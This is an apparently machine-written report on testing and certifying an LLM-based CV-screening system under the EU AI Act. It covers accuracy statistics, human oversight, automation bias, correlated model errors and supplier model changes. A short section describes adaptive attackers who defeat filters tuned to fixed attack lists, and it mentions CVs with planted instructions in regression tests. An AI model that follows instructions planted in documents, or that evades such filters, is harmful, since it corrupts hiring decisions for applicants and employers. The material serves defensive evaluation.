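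The correction is very uncertain because the provider has only estimated q₀ and q₁. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from about 88% to 100% in this example. They also show how to divide the labelled sample more efficiently. With 165 supported and 35 unsupported claims and similar error rates, the interval narrows to about 89% to 98%.

Human grading alone might work better than using the grader. If people checked 200 randomly chosen claims and found 187 supported, the interval would be about 89% to 96%. Lee and colleagues found that calibrated grading has its greatest advantage when about half the answers are correct, but a finished product should be right more often than that. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, none of the seven graders they examined would have given a more precise result than human grading with the same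 labelling effort, though GPT-4.1 mini would have done so on an easier benchmark.

If only 7% of claims are unsupported, people have to read about 1,500 claims to find 100 unsupported ones for testing the grader. Planting errors is quicker, but the grader may detect planted errors more easily than real ones. Human labels also contain mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these mistakes carry over into estimates of the grader's error rate. The simplest option may be to have two people check a few hundred claims for the declared figure, and to use the grader only for frequent checks between releases.

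### One test in full

Suppose the provider wants to declare how far the system's scores differ, on average, from those of a panel of recruiters. It takes 300 CVs, each from a different person. It writes the job requirements in five styles that employers might use, such as a list or a paragraph, and runs each CV with each style three times, for a total of 300 × 5 × 3 = 4,500 calls. The provider keeps its own prompt and the model version fixed because they are part of the product it sells. For each call, it records the system's score minus the panel's.

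*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that deciding which wordings count as equivalent requires a judgement about the task. For example, a requirement for "some" experience and one for "extensive" experience do not belong in the same test.

The differences from the panel vary for four reasons, each with its own variance:

- The system misjudges some CVs more than others (case variance, σ²c).
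- One style of requirements raises or lowers everybody's score (wording variance, σ²w).
- A style helps some applicants and harms others (case-by-wording variance, σ²cw).
- The same input gives different scores (run variance, σ²r).

Standard software for mixed-effects models can estimate all four. For N cases, V wordings and R runs, a simplified version of the formula from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the variance of the overall average:

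σ²c/N + σ²w/V + σ²cw/(NV) + σ²r/(NVR).

Suppose the four variances are 36, 1.25, 4 and 1. The table shows the margin of error, which is 1.96 times the square root of the result.

| Cases × wordings × runs | Calls | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 × 5 × 3 | 4,500 | ±1.2 |
| 300 × 5 × 1 | 1,500 | ±1.2 |
| 300 × 15 × 1 | 4,500 | ±0.9 |
| 300 × 1 × 15 | 4,500 | ±2.3 |

Running each call three times adds 3,000 calls but almost no precision. Repeating some calls is still worthwhile, because without repeats the provider can't separate the effect of wording from random variation. *Brittlebench* attributes up to half of the variation in models' results to wording, but it used single runs, so its figures are upper limits. Repeating the calls for 50 of the 300 CVs would probably be enough to estimate the variance between runs. Five wordings give only a rough estimate of the variance due to wording,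 so spare calls are better used to test more wordings.

A provider that tried only one wording and calculated the margin from the 300 cases alone would report about ±0.7 points, when the real margin is ±2.3. Its standard error would be 69% too small, in line with Messing's results from two applications, where the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Testing more CVs wouldn't fix this, because all of them would share the same wording.

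The best test design depends on the task. In Messing's safety test, the choice of grader mattered most. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going to five prompts and eight runs cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On a set of exam questions, most of the variance came from the questions. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the main sources of variance before running a full test.

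The average is of little use for judging the reliability of one applicant's score, because each applicant is scored only once. For a single score, the variances from wording and runs add up to 6.25, a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Run-to-run variation accounts for 16% of that variance in this example, so perfectly repeatable serving software would leave most of the instability. The provider can also use the same 4,500 scores to count how many applicants pass with some wordings and fail with others.

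### How many cases are enough

A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 cases without a failure put the upper limit at about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, the limit after n cases without a failure is close to 3/n. Showing that a parser invents graduation years in fewer than 1 in 1,000 CVs would therefore take about 3,000 CVs with no invented years.

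The cases have to be independent. Suppose the 300 cases are 60 CVs in five versions each, and the results for versions of the same CV have a correlation of 0.8. The effective number of cases is 300/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 71, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. Repeated runs of the same case are not independent either. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same programming task. At 0.95, even unlimited repetition could remove only 5% of the variance.

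Each group's figure needs a large enough sample from that group. If the test includes 30 applicants with foreign degrees and no failures among them, the true failure rate for that group could still be nearly 10%. Comparing groups requires even larger samples. With 300 people in each of two groups and an error rate of about 5%, a difference of less than about 3.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A provider that reports "no significant difference between groups" should therefore state how large a difference the test could have detected.

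### What an attack success rate has to include

This arithmetic does not apply to attacks, because it is valid only if the test cases are a random sample of those the system will meet, and attackers search for inputs that succeed. Blocking all 300 attacks on a fixed list does not show that fewer than 1% of future attacks will succeed, and filters that did well on such lists have failed against attacks adapted to them.

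The rate also rises with the number of attempts. Attempts are not independent, so the provider has to measure the rate for each attempt budget instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

A declared attack success rate has to come with a description of the attacker. The description should cover what they can change, what they know about the system, what feedback they get, how many attempts they have and what counts as success. For a CV-screening system, a realistic attacker might be a CV-writing service that can edit the whole CV, doesn't know the prompt and learns only whether each customer got an interview.

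### A sample declaration

The declaration below is for the screening system, and all its figures are invented. The assumed test uses 600 applications for ten vacancies, and a panel of recruiters judged 200 of the applications suitable. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

The system is intended to rank English-language applications for office jobs, with a pass mark of 70. The version tested was 3.2, with the language model and prompt versions listed in the release notes. The test data were real applications from the past year, one per person, none of them used in development.

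| What the provider measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Suitable applicants who passed | 184 of 200, or 92% (87–95%) |
| Unsuitable applicants who passed | 40 of 400, or 10% (7–13%) |
| Suitable applicants with foreign qualifications who passed | 34 of 40, or 85% (71–93%); too few to rule out a substantial disadvantage |
| Suitable applicants among the top ten | 84% on average; 60% for the worst vacancy |
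| Certificates | Precision 95% (93–97%), recall 91% (88–94%) |
| Graduation years invented when the CV gave none | 0 of 300 CVs; the true rate could be up to 1% |
| Statements in the written reasons that the CV supported | 380 of 400, or 95% (92–97%); two people checked one statement from each of 400 CVs |
| Applicants with the same result for all five wordings of the job requirements | 276 of 300, or 92% (88–95%); 54 of 75 among those within five points of the pass mark |
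| Manipulated CVs that gained more than ten points | 6 of 200; the attacker could edit the whole CV, did not know the prompt, and had five attempts per CV, learning only pass or fail after each |

**Expect lower accuracy with:** scanned CVs, two-column layouts, foreign qualifications and jobs unlike those tested.

These figures no longer apply if the employer changes the pass mark, or if the provider or its supplier changes the language model. The provider will then repeat the test and issue new figures.

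## Human review and fallback when the model fails

A screening system that meets all its declared figures will still misread some applications, and sometimes its language model will be unavailable. The Act addresses this through human oversight in Article 14 and redundancy and fail-safe plans in Article 15. Oversight only helps if people notice the model's mistakes. In studies, people have caught between about a fifth and nearly nine-tenths of the errors they were shown.

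### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. In the screening system, the provider would build in a button that reverses a rejection, while the employer would implement a minimum review time of four minutes per referred CV.

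The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output in any particular case
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state

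A further rule requires two people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. One recruiter can therefore review a job application alone.

The provider only has to enable awareness of automation bias. An on-screen warning might do that without making the oversight "effective", the standard in the article's first paragraph. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective.

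### Redundancy and fail-safe plans

Redundancy means having a second way to do the same job. A backup plan switches to it when the first way fails, while a fail-safe plan puts the system into a state where failure does little harm. According to Article 15, as published by the European Commission, robustness "may be achieved" by such means. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, treat sentences with "may" as permissions and leave them out of their list of 87 binding requirements. On that reading, a provider doesn't have to keep a backup model but must still make the system as resilient as possible.

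The table shows three ways to do this in the screening system.

| Design | When the system uses it | What happens to the application | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based path | The parser returns invalid output or withholds a required field | The applicant fills in a short form, and code checks fixed requirements such as a licence | Cannot judge experience described in free text |
| Second model | The first model is unavailable, or its supplier has replaced it | A model that the provider has already tested reads the CV | Needs its own thresholds and declared figures |
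| Stop and hand-over | The share of withheld fields jumps, or a recruiter presses the stop button | It stays undecided and goes to a recruiter with the original CV | Needs recruiters with enough time |

The rule-based path should stick to yes-or-no requirements, since keyword search was poor at picking the stronger candidate in Chen and Xiao's tests.

A safe state is harder to define for a screening system than for a factory robot, which usually does no more harm once it stops. If the screening system stops on the closing date, the unread applications must remain undecided, because rejecting them unread would cause the harm the stop is meant to prevent. One recruiter would need about 17 weeks to read 10,000 CVs at four minutes each, so the fallback plan must also cover who will read them or how far the employer will extend the deadline. Stopping the system doesn't correct earlier results,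 so the provider also needs records that let the employer find and reopen every application from the affected period.

### How often people catch the errors

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in which 528 people completed 1,526 CV-screening scenarios. They had four minutes per scenario to choose three of five candidates for interview. Without AI recommendations, or with recommendations that favoured neither group, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The candidates were about equally qualified, so the experiment shows how much a recommendation can influence close choices, but not whether people would miss an obvious mistake. Recruiters often face such close choices when they review applicants near the pass mark.

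Professionals can also be susceptible to discriminatory advice from a model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group received advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and was told this. That group was as likely to follow the advice as another group was to follow a model without those inputs. The 2023 experiment used a simpler kind of model that gave grades, not written text. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The Commission proposed the Act, and most of the researchers work for it.

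*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, found that doctors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when some of a language model's recommendations contained errors. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with correct recommendations, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Some physicians probably never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants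 consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were much less accurate when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

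Human reviewers did better in other studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon a correct estimate in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. That figure understates how often wrong advice misleads an expert who was right, because the 560 also include cases where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital notes, one of which contained invented procedures. All six physicians except the least experienced removed them. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

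The setting may explain part of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, while the effect was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own job. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and the notes of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot, but the trial didn't test whether they would notice an error.

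There are few measurements of how well human review works in law, though there are many embarrassing cases. According to Scientific American, lawyers keep filing documents with invented citations despite repeated warnings from judges. These cases don't show how many invented citations lawyers catch before filing.

### Fluent text and citations

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. Reviewers make errors of commission when they accept something wrong, such as a certificate the parser invented, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as a job the parser left out. *For the record* notes that omissions in a draft may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

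Speech-recognition errors often look odd on the page, which may be why reviewers removed so many of them, but an invented certificate reads as well as a real one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

Citations can also give false reassurance. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without access to sources and found that only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. Models whose answers seemed more relevant tended to be less accurate. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers swapped rows and columns in a table of extracted data and asked a model to check it. The model passed all 40 resulting wrong entries and cited page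 numbers in support. A busy reviewer could easily take those page numbers as proof that the entries had been checked.

But a citation can help if the reviewer can check it quickly. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A CV is short, so the software can show the relevant lines instead of a reference to them.

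### A second model as the reviewer

A second model costs less than a recruiter, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

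p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both. If the first checker also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the share accepted by both is 5%, ten times as many.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets, using classifiers that read each model's internal state. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. In the example, using models from different families would reduce the false claims both accept from about 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving the better checker's error rate to 2.5%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 1.9%, so accuracy can matter more than a different supplier. The measured benefit of mixing families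 was small, with both models accepting 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, mixing families was slightly worse. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that a checker from another family shared no fewer errors.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one text supported another, which is also what an entailment check on a CV summary does. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth

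9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9% of the time. Many of the items were ones on which people also disagree, so some of these "errors" are debatable. But the majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%, which is a poor return on eight extra models.

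Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so voting among them could not have given the right answer to those problems. The share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%.

The same problem appears in recruitment. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, and people rated a quarter of the pairs. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Errors were more correlated among more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models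 improve.

These results seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that a second model rarely repeated the first one's consistent errors. The type of answer probably explains much of the difference. Two parsers that misread a graduation year can give different wrong years, which exposes the error, but checkers that answer only "supported" or "not supported" always agree when both are wrong. A second model is therefore likely to be more useful for extracting a field again than for approving the first model's answer.

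A second model used as a reviewer also needs explicit instructions to look for errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12% of the errors planted in scientific manuscripts, and 22% when told to verify the content. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that two models working in sequence found mistakes in published guidelines that human reviewers had missed, but only when the prompt told the models to audit the text. A second model can therefore add to human review, provided nobody treats its approval as proof that the text is correct.

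### Ten thousand applications with 300 errors

Suppose the parser misreads 300 of 10,000 applications. The provider ranks all 10,000 by uncertainty, for instance by how often repeated samples differ, and sends the least certain 20% to recruiters. These 2,000 applications contain 180 of the errors. If the recruiters correct 80% of those, they fix 144 and miss 36. Another 120 errors are in applications they never reviewed, so 156 remain and the error rate falls from 3% to about 1.6%.

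At four minutes per application, the review takes about 133 hours. The table shows what happens if only the reviewers' success rate changes.

| Errors that reviewers correct | Fixed | Remaining | Review time per error fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 264 | 222 minutes |
| 50% | 90 | 210 | 89 minutes |
| 80% | 144 | 156 | 56 minutes |
| 95% | 171 | 129 | 47 minutes |
| 100% | 180 | 120 | 44 minutes |

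The lowest rate is close to that of the inexperienced radiologists, and 80% is close to that of the physicians who checked the discharge notes. Even perfect reviewers would leave 120 errors, because these were in applications that the parser gave high confidence scores and nobody reviewed.

If more applications are referred, reviewers will see some of these errors. Suppose the next 2,000 applications contain another 60 errors, bringing the total to 240. At the same 80% success rate, reviewers would fix 192 of them in 267 hours. But suppose the employer doubles the queue without adding staff, and the success rate drops to 60% because people rush. Reviewers would then fix 144 errors, the same number as without the extra referrals.

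Reviewers can also introduce errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), people marked errors in summaries, and experts who checked a sample of the marked passages found nothing wrong in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that people marked a statement as false when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source. In the example, 1,820 of the 2,000 referred applications are correct. If reviewers wrongly change 5% of these, they add 91 errors. The total number of errors is then 247 with an 80% success rate and 301 with a 50% success rate, compared with 300 without review.

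Having people review AI drafts doesn't always save time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial with 17 physicians. Reviewing AI drafts of discharge summaries took them about a minute less than writing the summaries from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Referrals took longer with AI drafts.

### What makes review effective

The most useful change is probably to show each extracted value beside the lines of the CV that support it. This should help reviewers confirm or reject values faster. It won't reveal a job the parser missed, so reviewers also need the whole CV, with any passages the parser didn't use highlighted.

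Reviewers can also read the CV and enter an important value, such as a graduation date, before they see the parser's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. Entering values first takes longer, so the provider might require it only for fields that could determine the outcome of an application.

A warning about each case may do more than a general one. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light combining ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which cue helped. Such a traffic light could also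 do harm when all the models share an error, because the reviewer would see a green light beside a false statement.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure didn't follow bad advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. The provider should therefore specify a minimum time per case and let the employer calculate how many staff it needs. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted clinic notes unedited. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes, but an employer that sees recruiters approve nearly everything within seconds has good reason to investigate.

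Recruiters must also feel free to overrule the system. In interviews after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation. Recruiters who have to justify every reversal but no approvals will soon learn to approve, so the employer can require a short reason for both.

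The employer can test the review process by adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue. If reviewers find the errors in 40 of 50 such cases, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. At four minutes each, the 50 cases add a little over three hours to the 133 hours of review. The errors should resemble those that pass the software checks, such as a start date recorded as a graduation date, because reviewers may find cruder mistakes more easily. The employer should also include correct cases to measure how often reviewers introduce errors into correct readings. All test cases should use invented applicants, so that no real person's result depends on a test.

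### Whether review only shifts the blame

A provider could sell a CV parser that misreads 3% of applications, tell employers to check the results, and cite that instruction when an applicant wrongly loses an interview. A recruiter with a minute per CV would catch few of the errors, but the employer would appear responsible. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers asymmetric. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the people exposed to it work for the deployer.

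The objection is justified when nobody measures the review, because the employer then takes on responsibility without knowing whether the review has reduced errors. It does not hold for review in general, since reviewers in the example with an 80% success rate remove nearly half of all errors, as long as they rarely change correct readings to wrong ones. Article 14 also does little to shield the provider from responsibility, because it directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Human review therefore cannot replace the accuracy that Article 15 requires.

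ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, proposed while the Act was still a draft that human oversight should be tested and not relied on where tests show it fails to prevent harm. A provider can apply this by declaring the system's accuracy without human review, and separately stating how many deliberately planted errors reviewers caught in tests and how long they had per case. If an employer's own reviewers catch only half of the planted errors, the provider's better figure for reviewers doesn't apply, and the employer has to allow more time per case or stop rejecting applicants on the system's results alone.

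## Showing conformity with a model supplied by another company

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment systems, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. If it rents the language model from another company, it is responsible for a component whose training data and internal tests it may never see, and which the supplier can change or withdraw.

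### What the supplier has to disclose

Article 53 of the Act requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documents. The fuller set, listed in Annex XI, covers the model's specification, the training process and the reasons for the main design choices. Only national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising such models, receive it. Companies that build the model into their own systems get the shorter set in Annex XII, which Punzi and colleagues describe as high-level information on the model, its development and the origin of its data. Everything in the shorter set is also in the fuller one, and the supplier may withhold trade secrets.

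The Commission's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models adds a standard form on which suppliers record details such as the model's intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements. The code is voluntary, and a supplier that doesn't sign it can show compliance in another way. The form largely follows the two annexes, so even a signatory need not disclose much more than they require.

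To help fill the gap, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements but, according to Punzi and colleagues, has not yet published any. In the meantime, a provider can borrow from the EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI or from sample clauses by the Society for Computers & Law, a professional association. But a small software company will probably have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. It should at least check that those terms allow use in recruitment, and choose another model if they don't.

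### The gaps that Punzi and colleagues found

Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist for recruitment systems. It has 94 requirements and 488 questions, with examples of evidence that could answer them. One question asks which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. To answer it, the provider could supply its prompts and the results of ablation tests, in which it removes one item from a CV and measures how much the score changes. If the model is open, the provider could also analyse the model's internals to see which features influenced the score.

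Another question concerns failures in outside systems that the product depends on. Punzi and colleagues mention model updates, service outages and changes in output, any of which could make scores inconsistent or unfair. The evidence they suggest includes version control, a fallback and monitoring for unusual outputs.

They conclude that the Act only partly guarantees the information a provider needs for such answers, and that the code does not fill the gaps. The employer then struggles to oversee the system, and the applicant may not get the explanation that Article 86 entitles them to. These conclusions come from legal analysis. Nobody has tested the checklist on a working recruitment system, so it is unclear which missing documents would prevent a provider from showing conformity.

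For Article 15, testing can replace some of the missing information.

| What the provider doesn't know | What it can do instead |
|---|---|
| How accurate the model is on CVs | Measure it, which is better evidence than the supplier's general benchmarks |
| Whether its test CVs were in the training data | Use new CVs that nobody has published |
| Which groups the training data represents poorly | Measure results for each group, though only for groups it thinks of testing |
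| How the supplier tested resistance to attack | Run its own adaptive attacks, probably with less money and expertise |
| Why an applicant got a particular score | Calculate scores from extracted facts, or use ablation tests |
| When the supplier will change the model | Very little without a contractual duty to give notice |

A provider with little bargaining power should therefore ask first for notice of changes to the model. Details of the training data would be useful, but they wouldn't show how well the model reads a two-column CV.

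### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Suppliers often offer a model under both a general name, which points to whichever version is current, and a dated name, which refers to one fixed version. Using the dated name is called pinning. A provider that uses the general name can sell a different system from the one it tested, because the supplier may update the model in between.

Pinning the model doesn't stop the supplier from changing its processors, serving software or safety filters, and even small changes in arithmetic can alter the output. To notice such changes, the provider can run a fixed set of CVs every night and compare the pass-or-fail results with a reference run. Suppose it uses 200 CVs, and about two results (1%) normally differ because of random variation. An alarm set to go off at seven or more differences would give a false alarm on fewer than one night in 200. If a change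 at the supplier raised the share of differing results to 5%, the alarm would have a nearly 90% chance of catching it on the first night.

Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the provider also needs a timetable for replacing them. With six months' notice, it might spend one week testing the replacement, four weeks resetting thresholds and having people check the results, two weeks on documents and four weeks informing employers. If it then waits eight weeks for open vacancies to close, it has used 19 of the 26 weeks. That leaves seven weeks to find another model if the first replacement fails.

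If the provider switched models before vacancies closed, people applying for the same job would get scores from different models. A provider that runs an open-weight model on its own servers never has to switch because a supplier has retired the model. But it has to pay for the hardware and handle security itself, and the model may be weaker than the best rented ones.

### How much behaviour changes between versions

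A newer version of a model can be worse at the same task. In the document test described earlier, GLM-4.6 invented missing facts more than four times as often as GLM-4.5. Suppose a parser looked for five items that a CV didn't contain. At those rates, if errors were independent, about 10% of such CVs would get at least one false entry with the older version and 40% with the newer one. CVs are much shorter than the documents in that test, so the real rates could be lower, but a provider that upgraded without testing would not know what they were.

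Newer versions can also be better: GPT-5.2 avoided the errors that GPT-5.1 had made in Monperrus's biography.

A new version of the model can shift scores even if it ranks applicants as well as before. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 10. With a pass mark of 70, about 21% of applicants pass. If the new version scores all the same applications three points higher, about 31% pass, or roughly 100 more people in every 1,000.

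### A fixed regression test before each switch

A regression test repeats the same cases on the old and new versions to find what has become worse. For the screening system, it should include CVs with missing facts, awkward layouts, foreign qualifications and planted instructions, as well as ordinary ones. The provider should keep the prompts and any automatic grader unchanged at first, so that it can attribute differences to the model. If it later has to adapt the prompt to the new version, it has to run the whole test again.

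Suppose a panel has judged 1,000 applicants, and the provider compares the two versions' pass-or-fail results with the panel's.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 896 | 34 |
| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 40 |

The old version was right 930 times and the new one 926 times, a drop of 0.4 percentage points. But 64 people got a different result from the new version. The provider should compare this with the number who get a different result when it runs the old version twice. If that number is 15, most of the 64 changes are probably due to the new model.

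Because both versions handled the same applicants, only the cases on which they differ affect the comparison. If b applicants became wrong, c became right and n took part, the change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The standard error of the change is √(64 − 0.016)/1,000, or 0.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.2. If the provider had decided beforehand to accept a loss of no more than 1 point, it could not yet approve the switch. Even with a measured difference of zero, it would need about 2,500 applicants to rule out a loss of more than 1 point.

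That is a lot of work for the panel, but the provider can reuse most of it for the next version. The provider should replace some cases each time, because developers who adjust prompts to the same test will gradually fit the system to it. New CVs also keep the test close to what applicants currently send.

The provider must also reset the thresholds for withheld fields and check whether the pass mark still makes sense. After that, it can run both versions on live applications without using the new version's results. This would catch problems missing from the test set, such as errors caused by a newly popular CV template.

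### Logs and monitoring after release

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For each application, a useful log contains the model and prompt versions, the text the model received, its output, the results of the software checks and any change by a recruiter. Without the version number, nobody could find the applicants affected by a faulty update. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Because they contain personal data, it also needs to set a date for deleting them.

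The Act also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale (post-market monitoring). Employers hold much of this data, so the sales contract has to give the provider access to it, preferably as totals rather than individual CVs.

Suppose the parser normally withholds at least one field for 30% of CVs. In a week with 1,000 CVs, chance alone would rarely move the share outside about 26% to 34%. If it rises to 40%, the nightly test on the fixed CVs helps find the cause. If the parser also withholds more fields for those CVs, the model or the software has changed. If their results are the same as before, the applicants or their CVs have probably changed.

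These signals won't reveal a model that confidently gives wrong answers. To find those errors, people have to check a random sample of finished applications against the original CVs, including applications that the system never referred for review. If 3% of applications contained an error, checking 100 a month would find at least one in about 95% of months. It would take several months to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 5%.

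### When an update is a substantial modification

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, the system needs a new assessment. An older system already on the market loses its grace period after a "significant change", which a recital treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

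The definition doesn't mention language models. The following classifications are therefore judgments about likely outcomes, not settled law.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The provider corrects a typing error in the prompt, and the test results stay the same | Probably not |
| The provider switches to a new model version under a plan in its first assessment, and every result stays within the limits set there | Probably not |
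| The provider makes the same switch without a plan, and recall for suitable applicants falls below the declared figure | Probably |
| The provider adds a model that compares the top ten CVs and recommends one | Probably, because it creates new ways to mislead the system |
| The provider starts selling a system for office jobs as a tool for selecting surgeons | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |

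It is unclear how specific the plan has to be. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act expressly protects changes that the provider determined in advance. Replacing one fixed model with another is different, and an authority might not accept that a provider "foresaw" a model that did not yet exist. A plan that names the test, the limits and the person who decides would be more convincing than a sentence reserving the right to update the model.

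A provider must keep its system performing consistently throughout the lifecycle, even if a supplier changes the model without telling anyone. The provider hasn't modified the system in the ordinary sense, but it should treat the change as its own once the nightly test detects it. This means stopping the system or falling back to another model if the results are outside the limits, and reopening affected applications.

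### Which standards a provider can use

A provider doesn't have to follow a technical standard. But a provider that follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, is presumed to conform with the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate areas.

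Of the relevant standards, only EN 18286, on quality management, has completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

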